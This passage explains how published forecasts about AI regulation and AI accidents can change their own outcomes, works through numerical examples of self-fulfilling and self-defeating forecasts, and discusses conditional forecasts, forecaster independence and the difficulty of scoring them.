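A published forecast can make its own outcome more likely. When the Commission proposed a delay, companies had a reason to expect one, and Modulos told those "planning around" it to return to the original deadline. Companies that stopped preparing would have made that deadline harder to enforce and strengthened the case for a delay. No one has measured how large this effect was.

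The forecaster can allow for such an effect if they know its size. Suppose a delay has a 40% chance if nobody predicts one, and each percentage point in a widely trusted forecast adds half a point:

chance of delay = 40% + 0.5 × published forecast

Publishing a forecast of 40% would raise the true chance to 60%, making the forecast too low. Only a forecast of 80% would remain correct after publication, because 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 80%.

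Warnings often make the event they predict less likely. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 60% chance if nobody issues a warning, and companies respond to a published forecast by taking precautions that lower the chance by half a percentage point for each point in the forecast. Publishing 60% would then lower the chance to 30%. The correct forecast is 40%, because publishing it would lower the chance by 20 points, to 40%.

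Sometimes no single number is correct. Suppose a government will tighten its rules only if a trusted forecast puts the chance of an accident above 50%. The chance is 80% under the current rules and 10% under the tighter ones. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the government acts and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 80%.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers with their conditions, 80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for another reason. An official who learns only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They think this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of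 the organisations whose futures they predict. A company that forecasts its own release dates, for example, can make the forecast come true or use it to influence investors and rivals.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives an accident a 10% chance if the government acts and an 80% chance if it doesn't. If the government acts and no accident follows, the 10% forecast gets a squared error of 0.01, but the 80% forecast, which the government relied on when it decided to act, remains untested. Checking it would require similar cases in which governments did nothing, and there may be very few of these for decisions about the most advanced AI.
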